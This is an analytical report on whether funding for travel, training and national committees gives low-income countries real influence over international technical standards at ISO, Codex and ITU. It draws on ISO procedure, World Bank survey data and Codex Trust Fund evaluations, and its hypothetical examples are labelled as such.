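# Whether participation funding gives poorer countries real influence over technical AI safety standards

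## How an international technical standard is made and what counts as influence over it

A technical standard is a document that sets requirements, definitions or test methods for products, processes or services, so that different people can work to the same specification. Standards specify, for example, the size of a freight container and the amount of pesticide that may remain on rice. Three organisations write many of the standards used worldwide. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), founded in 1947, is a federation of national standards bodies, usually one per country, and covers most industries. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which dates from 1963, covers food and belongs to two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which is older than both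 ISO and Codex, covers telecommunications.

Delegates from rich countries fill most of the seats on the committees that write standards. To broaden participation, the three bodies and their donors pay for travel, pair inexperienced national bodies with experienced ones, and train officials. All of this is participation funding, and it is meant to help, among others, poorer countries, meaning those in the World Bank's low-income and lower-middle-income groups. Committees are now choosing the metrics, tests and pass marks by which regulators and buyers will judge the safety of AI systems, so it matters for AI too whether the funding has changed the content of standards or only who attends the meetings. The answer depends on where in the process the content of a standard is decided, and on what would count as evidence that a particular country decided any of it.

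### Why a voluntary document can bind

International standards are voluntary unless national law makes them mandatory. Codex texts are voluntary and become enforceable only through national legislation or regulations, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *About Codex texts*. The same is true of ISO standards. The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations*, a chapter of its World Development Report 2025, says that a voluntary standard becomes a mandatory "technical regulation" when a country's law refers to it.

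Markets can also make a standard binding, without legislation. In *The Evolution of Administrative Law-Type Principles, Mechanisms and Practices*, a colloquium draft on ISO's procedures, Shamir-Borer (2006) wrote that demands from consumers, government purchasers, financiers and insurers make ISO standards binding in practice, and that courts treat the standards as a benchmark of reasonable conduct. A manufacturer whose largest customer requires a standard by contract has as little choice about following it as if the law required it.

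Trade law adds a third kind of pressure through two World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements, both in force since 1995. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product must use the relevant international standard "as a basis", unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, for instance because of climate or geography. The agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, which covers food safety, names Codex as the reference. A national food rule that conforms to a Codex standard is presumed legal, while a government that wants a stricter rule needs a scientific justification.

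Governments do depart from international standards, and a breach of the WTO agreements has consequences only if another government brings a complaint. Still, the agreements put a committee's wording into the law of countries that had nobody on the committee, and countries noticed this. The World Bank dates a marked rise in ISO membership among low- and middle-income countries to 1993, when governments expected the WTO to be created.

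The WTO also gave standards bodies a motive to pay for participation. Its committee on technical barriers to trade adopted six principles for deciding whether a standard counts as international. Under the last, the "development dimension", standards bodies should look for practical ways to help developing countries take part.

### One standard's life at ISO

Suppose a proposed standard for the batteries in small solar lanterns ends up requiring a battery to keep 80 per cent of its capacity after 500 charging cycles at 25 °C. This is a measurable requirement because it has a metric (capacity kept), a test method (500 cycles at 25 °C) and a pass mark (80 per cent). A country where lanterns spend the day in 40 °C heat would want a hotter test, and its chance of getting one depends heavily on when its delegate asks.

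ISO shares its rulebook, the *Directives*, with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes electrical standards. A single edition for both organisations took effect on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026). Under that edition, a project goes through a proposal, a working draft, a committee draft, two ballots and publication (ISO/IEC, 2026).

To propose a standard, a national body, a committee's secretariat or one of a few other eligible bodies files a form. The proposer nominates the project leader and must make every effort to attach a first draft, so everyone else usually has to argue against the proposer's numbers. The committee's participating members, the national bodies that have committed to work and vote in it, then have 12 weeks to decide, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. Approval requires two thirds of those voting, and at least four or five of the supporters,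 depending on the committee's size, must also promise to provide experts. At this stage, a delegate can still settle whether the scope includes use in hot climates. Widening the scope later requires consensus among the drafters and another two-thirds vote.

A working group, a small body of experts under the committee, writes the working draft. New rules now require every project to have one of these groups. Participating members and certain outside organisations appoint the experts, but a country that is only an observer on the committee cannot. The experts act in a personal capacity, not as national representatives, and decide by consensus without voting. The standard is easier to change at this stage than at any later one. For example, someone who brings laboratory results showing that cheap cells fail at 40 °C may get the test temperature changed in an afternoon.

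**Committee draft.** The secretariat, the national body that runs the committee's business, sends the draft to participating members and observers, normally for eight weeks. ISO/IEC describe this as the principal stage for considering comments from national bodies. The committee must respond to every comment, but it can refuse the change requested. A country that asks for a hotter test at this stage is asking to change a number the experts have already agreed on, and its comment competes with those from every other country. Since October, the chair, working with the secretariat and the drafting leaders, can skip this stage without a committee decision.

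The draft moves on when the chair finds consensus, which the rules define as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leadership decides which interests count as important. The leadership must hear sustained opposition and try in good faith to resolve it, but the objector has no veto. A country with many lantern users but no lantern industry could have trouble persuading a chair that its interests are important.

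In the enquiry ballot, all national bodies, including those outside the committee, have 12 weeks to vote on the draft. It passes if at least two thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions are not counted, nor are negative votes without technical comments. If 60 national bodies vote, 30 of them participating members, then negative votes from 11 participating members or from any 16 bodies will stop the draft. One country cannot stop the draft on its own, but the comment attached to its negative vote goes back to the drafters, who can still make technical changes. The rules forbid conditional "yes" votes, so a country cannot use one to bargain for changes.

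**Final ballot and publication.** If the drafters have made technical changes, the final draft goes to a six-week ballot with the same approval thresholds. Members can accept or reject the draft but not change it, and the secretariat keeps any technical comments for the next review. An enquiry draft that has passed and needs no technical changes is published without this ballot. Changing a requirement after publication, such as making a test hotter, takes a revision, which is a new project with its own drafting and ballots.

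The World Bank calls this a double layer of consensus, first among experts and then across countries. The rules ask each national body to make its technical position clear early, and warn that raising substantial comments for the first time at a meeting is counter-productive, since other delegations cannot consult at home. A delegate funded to attend a plenary meeting therefore arrives when much of the text is already settled, and may have little influence unless somebody at home has done the testing and sent in the results beforehand. ISO also cancels a project that does not reach the final ballot within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year, so project leaders have a reason to resist late objections, even good ones.

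Control of the process matters more than voting power. The secretariat prepares the committee draft, arranges the handling of comments, draws up the agenda and nominates the chair. The chair has no vote but decides when there is consensus. The secretariat, the chair, the working group's convenor and the project leader must all set aside their national positions. Officeholders who follow this rule may gain less for their countries than an outsider would guess, but they will still know before anyone else which questions are open.

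### What differs at Codex and ITU

The members of Codex are governments and the European Union. A government or a Codex committee usually proposes a text, the Commission decides whether to take it up, and the draft passes through eight steps with two rounds of comments. Electronic working groups continue drafting between meetings, and FAO notes that members who cannot attend in person can contribute to them. For residues and additives, a separate panel of scientists assesses the risk before the committee sets a limit, so a delegate who objects to a limit needs data more than persuasive speaking.

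The Codex Alimentarius Commission's rules of procedure require members to make every effort to agree by consensus and allow a vote on a standard only when those efforts have failed. Each country then has one vote, and a simple majority decides. The European Union can cast the votes of all its member states present on matters within its competence. If most of a region's members ask for a standard meant for that region, only the region's members may vote on it, so African governments, for example, can vote on an African standard without being outvoted by rich countries.

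Votes on standards are rare, but one was held over the maximum residue limits for zilpaterol, a drug that makes cattle put on muscle. The limits had spent about ten years in Codex. In November 2023 the Commission voted first on whether to proceed to adoption, and then adopted them (Food Law News, *Maximum residue limits for zilpaterol adopted by Codex Alimentarius Commission*, 2023).

Money influences who chairs committees more openly at Codex than at ISO, because the country that chairs a worldwide Codex committee pays its running costs. Turkey's Ministry of Agriculture and Forestry lists the Netherlands as host for contaminants, the United States for food hygiene, Canada for labelling and China for additives. The regular budget pays for delegates' travel only if they are Executive Committee members from developing countries, and a separate trust fund exists to fill that gap. Revising a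 finished standard is about as laborious as at ISO. According to an older Codex manual on FAO's website, revisions go through the same procedure as new texts, apart from editorial and consequential changes.

ITU is an intergovernmental organisation, but companies can also join its sectors and work alongside governments. Study groups write its standards, called Recommendations, from contributions, which are written proposals that members submit before a meeting. An editor merges the contributions into a draft. A delegate who has submitted nothing can comment on other people's text but has no proposal of their own under discussion.

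Most technical texts on the telecommunications side then go through a quick procedure built around a four-week last call for comments. Texts with regulatory or policy implications take a slower route, in which only governments decide and a text is approved only if no government present opposes it. A single poorer country therefore has something close to a veto over these texts, which it does not have in ISO or Codex.

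### Five levels of evidence

Claims that a country has gained influence rest on very different kinds of records, which are useful to sort by how directly they relate to the standard's content.

| Level | What counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attendance | A delegate took part in a meeting, in the room or online | Whether the delegate contributed anything |
| 2. Activity | The country sent comments or contributions, or its delegate spoke | Whether anyone acted on them |
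| 3. Office | Someone from the country held the chair, the secretariat or the lead on a draft | Whether the office altered any wording |
| 4. Requested change | The final text differs from an earlier draft in a way the country asked for | Whether the text would have changed anyway |
| 5. Attributable change | The content differs in a way that would not have occurred without the support | Whether the difference did the country any good |

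The lantern standard shows how much the third and fourth levels can differ. In a hypothetical case, a low-income country uses donor money to join the committee for the first time, as a participating member. Over three years its delegate attends five of six meetings, submits 14 comments, all about heat, and speaks to each one. The committee elects her vice-chair. The working group answers every comment, as the rules require, and explains that no laboratory has supplied data for cycling at 40 °C. The published standard keeps the test at 25 °C. Its text is identical to what the committee would have issued without her, although her country's attendance, activity and office have all risen from nothing.

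Countries do not always move through the levels in order. An observer that sends one well-documented comment without attending a meeting can reach the fourth level while skipping most of the first three. Requested changes also vary greatly in importance. A tally of accepted comments counts a corrected unit symbol the same as a new pass mark, so a high acceptance rate means little until someone reads what the committee accepted. A delegate who gets a harmful clause removed from a draft also has influence at the fourth level, but because the removal may leave no new wording, it can be found only by comparing successive drafts.

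### Two problems of inference

Getting from the fourth level to the fifth means knowing what would have happened without the support, and two things make that hard.

Funded countries may have been more interested in standards work before they received any money. A government that applies for a travel grant, names a contact point and prepares a position has already shown more interest than one that doesn't, and it might have found the money elsewhere. If funded countries then comment more than unfunded ones, the grants may not explain all of the difference. The same problem affects a World Bank finding that standards a country helped to develop are more likely to be among the five best-selling there. Participation may have made those standards fit local needs better, but the correlation could also arise because national bodies choose committees by national priority and available expertise,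 and would naturally join those whose standards their firms were going to buy anyway. Comparing a country with itself before and after a grant helps somewhat, though a country may apply in the same year that a trade dispute has increased its interest. Better evidence would come from grants whose timing or eligibility rules were unrelated to countries' interest.

The other difficulty is that a country may get what it wanted because a powerful member wanted it too. Food Safety News' *Codex adopts outbreak guidelines other standards debated* (2023) reports that at an earlier session the United States, Chile, Uruguay and Zimbabwe had supported the zilpaterol limits, while the European Union, the United Kingdom, Russia, Saudi Arabia and China were among those strongly opposed. When the Commission adopted the limits, Zimbabwe, a lower-middle-income country, got the outcome it had backed, but nothing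 here indicates that its support made the difference. A count of positions that prevailed would still record a success for Zimbabwe. Cases in which the text changed after a poorer country asked for something that the large members opposed or had not thought of are stronger evidence of influence. A small country's vote can still matter when it sides with a rich member and the margin is narrow, so the adopted text alone cannot show whether the small country had influence.

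### Who counts as a developing country

Much of the published record uses the category "developing country" instead of sorting countries by income. In United Nations statistics, that category includes both Burundi, one of the world's poorest countries, and China, which hosts a Codex committee and has the industry to staff working groups in almost any field.

ISO says publicly that more than three quarters of its members come from developing countries. The World Bank counts 173 ISO members, of which 113, or 65 per cent, fall below its high-income line. Three quarters of 173 is about 130, so if the two counts cover the same membership, ISO's developing-country category must include at least 17 countries that the World Bank classes as high-income. The poorer countries, meaning those classed as low-income or lower-middle-income, number 66, or 38 per cent.

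An average across all developing countries can be badly misleading. If nine countries sit on three committees each and a tenth sits on 700, the average is about 73, which describes none of them. Real participation is similarly skewed, even within one income group. Among the lower-middle-income standards bodies that answered a World Bank and ISO survey, the mean number of committees in 2024 was 41 and the median was 5. Trends can mislead in the same way. If China took over 20 more secretariats and Burundi took none, developing countries' share of secretariats would rise, and a reader looking for the effect of participation funding could easily credit the funding with a change that China paid for itself.

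## Membership records and surveys of who takes part

Between March and June 2025, the World Bank and ISO surveyed national standards bodies about their work in international committees. They sent the questionnaire to all 173 ISO members, and 116 completed it, according to the World Bank's *National Standards Bodies* (2025). The 173 include 43 correspondent and subscriber members, which have fewer rights than full members. The results below cover participation in 2024 and come from the World Bank's chapter on international standards organisations.

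| Countries | Bodies that answered | Share taking part in any committee | Committees per body, mean (median) | Delegates sent to plenary meetings per body, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 13 of 24 | 62% | 20 (3) | 9 (1) |
| Lower-middle-income | 28 of 42 | 86% | 41 (5) | 14 (3) |
| Upper-middle-income | 34 of 47 | 94% | 125 (48) | 65 (5) |
| High-income | 41 of 60 | 90% | 228 (70) | 525 (58) |

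### Means and medians

In every row the mean is far above the median, so a few very active bodies account for most of each group's participation. In the low-income group, a mean of nine delegates implies about 117 in total if all 13 bodies answered the question. The median is one, so seven of the bodies sent no more than one delegate each. The other six therefore sent roughly 110, an average of about 18 each, though a single body could have sent most of them.

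A donor could easily misread such an average. Suppose a travel fund pays for 39 extra delegates, all from the most active of the 13 bodies. The mean rises by a third, from nine to 12, but the median stays at one and the other 12 countries have the same number of delegates as before.

Participation by rich countries is just as uneven. The 41 high-income bodies that answered sent about 21,500 delegates, but 21 of them sent at most 58 each, so the other 20 sent more than 20,000. The 41 bodies from poorer countries that answered sent about 500 delegates altogether, or one for every 42 from the high-income bodies. All these figures cover only plenary meetings, not working groups.

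*Who Writes the Rules?*, the World Bank Group's account of a meeting it held with ISO in Geneva, reports that high-income countries belong to an average of 228 committees and low-income countries to 20, a ratio of about 11 to one. The medians are 70 and three, a ratio of about 23 to one, so the averages understate the relative gap between typical countries.

A May 2025 copy of ISO's member list suggests which countries raise the averages. Among low-income countries, Uganda was on 142 committees, the Democratic Republic of the Congo on 76 and Burkina Faso on 14. If Uganda and the Congo both answered the survey and reported similar numbers, they would account for more than four fifths of its low-income total of about 260 memberships. The lower-middle-income group is just as mixed. Egypt was on 379 committees, close to Denmark's 391 and more than three times Estonia's 110, while Lesotho, a correspondent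 member, was on two.

The World Bank also expresses the means as percentages, with low-income countries taking part in 7 per cent of ISO's active technical committees and high-income countries in 84 per cent. These percentages match 20 and 228 divided by 270, the number of full technical committees. However, ISO has another 509 subcommittees, and the World Bank describes the survey count as including subcommittees and IEC committees. Including ISO's subcommittees in the denominator reduces the shares to under 3 per cent and about 29 per cent, and adding the IEC's committees would lower them further. The ratio between rich and poor countries stays the same, but a typical rich country no longer appears to sit on nearly every committee.

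The same weakness affects a broader claim in a World Bank press release (2025) that developing countries sit, on average, on less than a third of the ISO committees that determine global standards. Pooling the survey's three lower income groups gives a consistent figure, a mean of about 75 committees, or 28 per cent of 270. But upper-middle-income countries, including China, account for three quarters of the pooled total, and the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) ranks China as the most active participant across ISO and the IEC.

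Non-response adds to the uncertainty, because just over half of the low-income members answered, against about two thirds or more in each of the other groups. A body that does no committee work has little reason to fill in a questionnaire about it, so the 11 that did not reply were probably less active than the 13 that did. If none of the 11 sent a delegate, the low-income mean would be about five instead of nine. The survey could also understate participation, because one busy country has a large effect on the mean of such a small group. Removing Uganda would halve the mean number of committees to about 10 if it is among the 13, and adding it would raise the mean to about 29 if it is not.

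### Who the delegates are

Among delegates from high-income countries, 57 per cent work for companies and 13 per cent for standards bodies. Among those from low-income countries, about a fifth work for companies and 49 per cent for standards bodies. This difference probably affects what delegates can do in meetings. An engineer from a battery manufacturer may have years of test results and a commercial reason to argue over a pass mark. A standards-body official who follows several unrelated committees is less likely to have either.

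Many standards bodies in low-income countries also calibrate instruments or test products, so their officials may have useful data of their own to contribute. But those other duties take up most of their staff. According to the World Bank, an average of 18 per cent of employees at bodies in low-income countries work on developing standards, compared with 36 per cent in high-income countries. The median annual budget is about $2.1 million in low-income countries and $13.2 million in high-income ones. Staff in the poorer bodies also get less help from industry, which does much of the preparatory work in richer countries.

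Delegates also attend for different reasons. Asked about the main benefits of taking part, 62 per cent of low-income bodies and 83 per cent of high-income bodies named influence over the development and content of standards. Among the low-income bodies, 69 per cent named cooperation with other countries and regional partners, and 46 per cent named learning about standards that their country might adopt. A delegate who says nothing in a meeting may have come to learn or to work with other countries, so her silence does not necessarily show that the committee ignored her.

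Who decides which committees a standards body joins also tends to vary with the country's income. Among bodies in low-income countries, 54 per cent cite a national standardisation strategy and 46 per cent a direct government decision. Industry requests matter more as income rises, but funding a delegate's travel does not create a domestic industry that wants a particular clause.

### Food and information technology

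Participation varies as much by subject as by income. The World Bank used ISO's administrative data to identify the countries on technical committees in each sector, counting only standards whose development began in 2015 or later. Low-income countries make up 14 per cent of ISO's members and 13.1 per cent of the countries on food and agriculture committees, a nearly proportionate share. On committees for information technology, graphics and photography, their share is 1.4 per cent, the lowest of any sector, while high-income countries make up 85.8 per cent.

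ISO's committee on AI belongs to the information technology sector. The average committee in that sector has 9.5 member countries in these data, so low-income countries' 1.4 per cent share means roughly one low-income member for every seven or eight committees, compared with one or two on each food committee. Information technology committees also have many more individual members, 3,194 on average, and 69 per cent of them come from industry.

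The World Bank links the pattern to product complexity, with fewer lower-income countries taking part as complexity rises. Food and minerals fit this at the low end and information technology at the high end, but the relationship is loose. Health, medicine and laboratory equipment has the highest complexity score, yet its low-income share is 3.5 per cent, more than double that of information technology. Even countries that import nearly all their medical equipment have hospitals and health ministries with an interest in how it performs.

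Counting standards instead of seats gives a very different result. The World Bank also reports that technology and innovation, a broad group that includes information technology, accounts for 41 per cent of the standards that low-income countries took part in developing, more than any other group. Both results can be true because an information technology committee averages 149 standards and a food committee 51. If sitting on a committee counts as taking part in all its standards, one seat in information technology adds about three times as much to a country's total as one seat in food. A country could therefore reach a high total without reading most of the drafts.

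### Adoption and speed

In the World Bank's analysis, countries are more likely to adopt the standards they helped to develop and to buy them in large numbers. Both correlations may look like signs of influence.

The survey gives some support to the idea that countries join a committee because they are already interested in its standard. Nearly half of the low-income bodies, and 54 per cent of the lower-middle-income ones, said that a main benefit of taking part was learning about standards they might adopt. Widely popular standards could also produce some of the correlation, because they would attract both members and buyers nearly everywhere. The five best sellers across all countries include ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security.

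Adoption is a doubtful measure of influence, because a country can adopt a standard it had no part in shaping. The changes that national bodies make to an international standard before adopting it might be more revealing. In every income group, the reason they give most often for these changes is local climate. If countries made fewer such changes to standards they had helped to write than to comparable standards they had not, that would suggest that their participation had improved the fit. The published figures do not include this comparison, and it would miss some cases, because bodies in low-income countries tend not to adopt a standard their country cannot comply with, whereas bodies elsewhere often adopt a less strict version.

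Standards also appear three to four months sooner, on average, when a high-income country holds the secretariat. Experienced staff and a larger budget could explain that, but so could the kind of work these secretariats take on. Average development time varies much more by field, from 2.0 years in food and agriculture to 3.2 years in security, safety and risk. A shorter timetable could help a poorer country by bringing the standard into use earlier, or hurt it by leaving less time to find a laboratory and test a product before the text is fixed.

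The World Bank also found that each additional country on a committee is associated with about three more days of development time, whatever the country's income. At that rate, twenty more members would add about two months, a modest delay for wider participation. The added time is little evidence of what the extra members achieved, because a committee could spend three days on a serious argument about a test method or on handling another set of routine comments.

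### The position in 2004

An older study gives a baseline, though it groups countries by region, not income. In *Who Develops ISO Standards?*, Morikawa and Morrison (2004) of the Pacific Institute, a research organisation in California, counted the participating members of all 188 of ISO's technical committees at the time. Western European countries made up 12 per cent of ISO's full members but, on average, 48 per cent of a committee's participating members. Africa and Central and South America together made up 44 per cent of full members and 7 per cent of participating members.

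Committee secretariats were even more concentrated. Western Europe held 58 per cent of them, North America 19 per cent, Africa 3 per cent, and Central and South America 1 per cent. Asia, which here includes Japan and South Korea, had 22 per cent of participating members but only 10 per cent of secretariats.

Morikawa and Morrison also compared membership with attendance in a large committee on environmental management, using participant lists from its annual meetings between 1997 and 2003. African countries made up 15 per cent of the committee's participating members but 3 per cent of attendees, while North American countries made up 4 per cent of participating members and 12 per cent of attendees. Regions usually sent more delegates when they hosted. Asia, which hosted four of the seven meetings, supplied 43 per cent of attendees. As in the 2025 survey, standards organisations supplied the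 largest share of delegates from less developed regions.

ISO had been trying to widen participation since at least 1961, when it set up a committee on developing countries. Its programmes included training, fellowships and sponsored travel to meetings. Morikawa and Morrison concluded that more than 40 years of recognising the problem had brought no significant improvement in participating membership. Their evidence for that long period is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because they had each committee's membership only at a single date, around 2003, and used the order in which ISO had created the committees as a stand-in for time. This method would treat a country that joined a 1950s committee in 2001 as a long-standing participant. The attendance lists for environmental management do track changes over time, and they also show no clear improvement for developing countries, but they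 cover only one committee over seven years.

The same study describes an early example of paid participation. In 2001 ISO created a committee on water services, partly on the argument that its standards would help people in less developed countries who lacked a good water supply. No participating member from a less developed region sent anyone to the first plenary meeting, in Paris. At the second, the committee's French chair proposed that each industrialised country sponsor a developing one, and France later paid for delegates from Morocco. France had 26 of the committee's 91 registered delegates, twice as many as any other country, and was home to two of the world's largest private water companies. Morocco's attendance rose, but the study does not record what its delegates asked for.

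Reserved seats did not guarantee attendance either. ISO set aside two places for Africa on the advisory group that considered a standard on social responsibility, but the African representatives missed more than half of the in-person meetings. Morikawa and Morrison attributed such absences to a lack of resources, which a travel grant can help with.

### Beyond the attendance list

These membership lists and surveys are evidence of attendance, the first level, although a participating member may send nobody. They also give some evidence of holding office, the third level. For example, ISO's website lists the Uganda National Bureau of Standards as the secretariat of a subcommittee on terminology for microbeam analysis, a way of examining materials with a beam of electrons, and Evans Ogwal as the subcommittee's chair until the end of 2026. That is a real responsibility for a low-income country,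 but the listing does not show whether Uganda's role has changed any definition.

Counts of chairs and secretariats also leave out much of the leadership that affects the content of standards. ISO has more than 2,500 working groups, each with a convenor, and every new standard has a project leader. Neither the 2004 study nor the World Bank's tables break these posts down by income group. The published totals therefore exclude a country's role in leading the drafting of an important test method, but include its chairing of a subcommittee with hardly any work in progress.

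In 2004 Morikawa and Morrison complained that ISO kept no consistent record of who attended its meetings, and in 2025 the World Bank still got its delegate numbers by surveying the national bodies. The Bank's published totals do not separate delegates who travelled on a grant from those whose own country or employer paid. Any number of the roughly 110 people from the six most active low-income bodies may have had sponsors, so the survey cannot even show whether participation funding raised attendance.

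## Evaluations of the Codex Trust Fund

From 2004 to 2015, FAO and WHO ran the Codex Trust Fund, a central fund that paid for delegates to attend Codex meetings. According to FAO, it supported 2,359 participants from developing countries and transition economies (mostly formerly communist countries). A second fund, started in 2016, concentrated on national food-standards systems instead of travel, and by 2025 it was short of money.

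### Paying the fare

When FAO and WHO announced the Codex Trust Fund, Lewis reported for SciDev.Net that an official evaluation of Codex in 2002 had pointed to the need for such a fund. The two agencies hoped to raise US$40 million over 12 years, or about $3.3 million a year. UN News' *$40 million UN trust fund to help poor countries food safety forum* says the cost of attending meetings and working groups had kept many developing countries from taking a full part in Codex.

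A travel grant is enough if the fare is the only obstacle, but not if a country has no laboratory data or agreed position for its delegate to present. At least on paper, the fund was designed to do more than pay for travel. Its three intended outputs were wider participation (more countries at meetings), stronger overall participation, and more scientific and technical participation.

The 2002 evaluation also led the Commission to meet more often, which made attendance more expensive. The Commission had normally met every two years, and in 2003 it discussed meeting annually. According to the session report on FAO's website, most delegations favoured the idea because it would speed up the work, and many said that the trust fund or some other source would have to help with the added cost and workload. Annual sessions doubled the number of trips a country needed to attend them all. Some of the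 fund's travel money therefore paid for the extra trips that the faster timetable required, and the number of funded trips could have risen even if the same countries attended the same share of sessions as before.

Donors and recipients disagreed about who should be eligible. According to FAO's record, Wim van Eck, who chaired the group designing the fund, told the 2003 session that the group had revised the criteria to balance the "sometimes conflicting wishes" of the two sides. Strict criteria would have concentrated the money on the poorest countries, while looser ones would have given more countries fewer trips each. Members also argued over private money, which was awkward because Codex sets limits on what food companies may sell. Van Eck made clear that the fund's scientific output did not extend to the joint FAO/WHO scientific bodies, so the fund might help a country send a scientist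 to a Codex committee but not to the expert panels that assess risks.

The fund began work in March 2004, after contributions reached a threshold of $500,000, one-eightieth of the target. According to FAO, some members at that year's Commission session stressed that training should not be the fund's main focus, since FAO and WHO had other budgets for it. The Commission also asked for more attention to how effectively the funded countries took part. In 2005, some members wanted the fund to pay for other activities as well, according to FAO's report of that year's session. The second fund eventually made training and other national preparation its main focus, contrary to what some members had wanted in 2004.

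### What the participant count leaves out

The fund supported 2,359 participants over 12 years, or just under 200 a year. FAO (2007) reported that about 250 were receiving assistance in 2007, and that Brazil and Malaysia intended to become the first developing countries to contribute to the fund. If 100 countries had shared 200 trips a year equally, each would have had two. That is enough to follow two committees that meet annually, provided the same person goes each time, but Codex has many more committees, and a text can take years to pass through one.

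The total does not show how many of these participants would have attended without the fund's support. A ministry that wins a grant for a meeting it had already budgeted for can spend its own money on something else. If a quarter of the participants would have attended anyway, the fund added about 1,770 attendances instead of 2,359. If the ministry used the savings to send a second delegate, the fund did raise attendance, but its count would not include that delegate.

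The total also does not show what the delegates did at the meetings. FAO reports over 1,100 training participants on one page and over 1,200 on another, but the discrepancy matters little because neither figure shows whether the training led to any comments.

A count of funded participants is least useful for finding out what happened after the funding ended. Support under the first fund was temporary, and Codex members called the countries that no longer qualified "graduates". A graduate drops out of the count in the year its support stops, whether its government then pays for delegates to attend or sends no one. Telling these outcomes apart requires the Codex committees' participant lists, which include everyone who attended, regardless of who paid.

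A 2010 paper for FAO's regional conference for Latin America and the Caribbean records that several delegations, discussing a document on developing countries' participation, asked for an analysis of the trust fund's impact on broadening participation rather than statistics alone. Their request was still about attendance, the easiest of the three outputs to measure.

### The 2010 review and the final evaluation

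The fund's mid-term review came in 2010. Early assessments had found that the fund succeeded in getting delegates to meetings and had called for more effort on the other two outputs. In 2010 the Codex committee for North America and the South West Pacific, whose members include large donors and small island states, generally supported a similar shift in emphasis, according to the University of Reading's *Food Law News* (2010). The committee wanted the fund to build up national structures so that countries could take part effectively.

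It also agreed that Codex needed to ensure that graduate countries kept attending, and that members should consider extending the fund later. This suggests that members thought attendance might fall once the grants stopped, though it does not show how far attendance fell. If the first fund had led governments to see the value of Codex and take over the cost of travel, graduates would have needed no special attention. Attendance would last only as long as the grants if the fund had worked as a subsidy.

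The final evaluation ran from June 2014 to February 2015. According to WHO (2025), it was meant to assess the fund's functioning and results after ten and a half years, and to inform discussions about what FAO, WHO and the member states might do next. In 2015, all Codex members agreed to a proposal for a successor at the Commission's 38th session. The successor's founding document, WHO's *Codex Trust Fund-2* (2015), is dated December.

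The evaluators finished about ten months before the fund closed, so they could observe what happened after support ended only in countries that had graduated early. If the better-off countries graduated first, as they would under a rule based on income, they were also the ones most able to pay for their own travel. Steady attendance among them would therefore have been a poor guide to what would happen in a poorer country such as Burundi.

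WHO's summary of the evaluation mentions no comparison group, though the evaluators may have used one. Without a comparison group, evaluators can still check whether the money reached the right countries and ask officials what prevented them from commenting, and that may be most of what is needed to design a successor fund. But a rise in comments from funded countries between 2004 and 2014 would be hard to interpret without knowing what happened in similar unfunded countries. WTO membership and food exports were growing and email was making it easier to comment from home, so comments from developing countries could well have risen anyway.

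### The staggered end of support as an experiment

The first fund's rules could have supplied the missing comparison, because by 2010 some countries had graduated and lost their grants while others still had support. Researchers could compare the change in the first group with the change in the second over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new online system for comments, would cancel out.

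The figures below are invented to show how this would work. Ten countries lose their support at the end of 2009, while ten others keep theirs until 2013. Each figure is an average per country per year.

| Countries | Meetings attended, 2007–2009 | Meetings attended, 2010–2012 | Written comments, 2007–2009 | Written comments, 2010–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support ended in 2009 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
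| Support continued | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

Attendance fell by three meetings a year in the first group and did not change in the second, so losing the grant halved a country's attendance. Comments fell by one in the first group and rose by one in the second. Without the cut, the first group would presumably have gone from 10 comments to 11, so it lost two out of 11. In this made-up case, the travel money accounted for a good deal of the attendance but much less of the commenting, which officials could do from home. If comments had also fallen by half, that would be an argument for paying the fares.

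Most of the material for a real evaluation is public. Codex session reports list participants and name the countries leading working groups, and Codex posts members' written comments. The fund's accounts would show when each country's support ended. With more work, researchers could also compare successive drafts and count the requests that committees accepted, which would measure changes in the text as well as attendance and activity.

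The main threat to such a study is the rule that decided when each country graduated. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends if both had kept their grants. If richer countries left first, they may already have been hiring food scientists and opening laboratories faster than the rest, and would then have kept up their comments for reasons unrelated to the fund. Researchers could check whether the two groups followed parallel trends before 2009. They could also compare only countries just above and below an eligibility line, which should be very similar, although there may be too few of them to detect anything but a large effect.

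Countries may also have known in advance when their support would end. A ministry in its last year has reason to use every funded trip, which would raise attendance just before the cut and exaggerate the drop that followed. Leaving out the final year would remove most of this bias.

A harder problem is that a grant's effects can outlast it. An official who learned over five years how a committee works still knows this after the grant expires. If a country keeps submitting comments after it graduates from the fund, this could mean that the fund never influenced its comments or that the influence lasted. Distinguishing between these explanations requires data from before 2004, when no country had support, and a comparison of countries that joined the fund early with those that joined late.

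### From travel to national committees

The second fund opened in January 2016. Its stated aim was to move from widening participation to building what FAO called "strong, solid and sustainable national capacity to engage in Codex". It needed $3.3 million a year to support every eligible country at least once over 12 years, or $39.6 million in total, which was almost exactly the first fund's target.

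The case for the change is that a delegate needs a position to present, and a position on the maximum level of a contaminant affects several ministries as well as farmers, importers and laboratories. Many countries have a national Codex committee to settle such questions and an office, called a contact point, that handles correspondence with Codex. Where the committee is inactive, a funded delegate has to improvise or keep quiet. An active committee can also send comments to meetings that nobody from the country attends, and it retains its knowledge when one official changes jobs.

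Countries had to apply for the new money, alone or in groups, and successful applicants received support for up to three years. A copy of a call for applications on fundsforNGOs shows that countries could still spend the money on travel, but for no more than two delegates. They could also use it for help with preparing technical work and for "coaching", in which an expert on a particular Codex committee worked with officials before, during and after a session. Coaching addresses a weakness of travel grants, because the time before a session is when a country can still gather evidence and find allies.

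One project recorded by WHO included plans to send one expert each to the committees on contaminants, pesticide residues and general principles, and another to the Commission's Executive Committee. It also included a risk-assessment workshop for 15 people, training in the use of scientific data, and the purchase of rapid test kits for generating data. This combination is much closer than travel funding alone to what a country would need to argue for a different limit. The kits might be the weak point, since rapid tests are usually better at flagging suspect samples than at producing the precise measurements committees use to set maximum levels.

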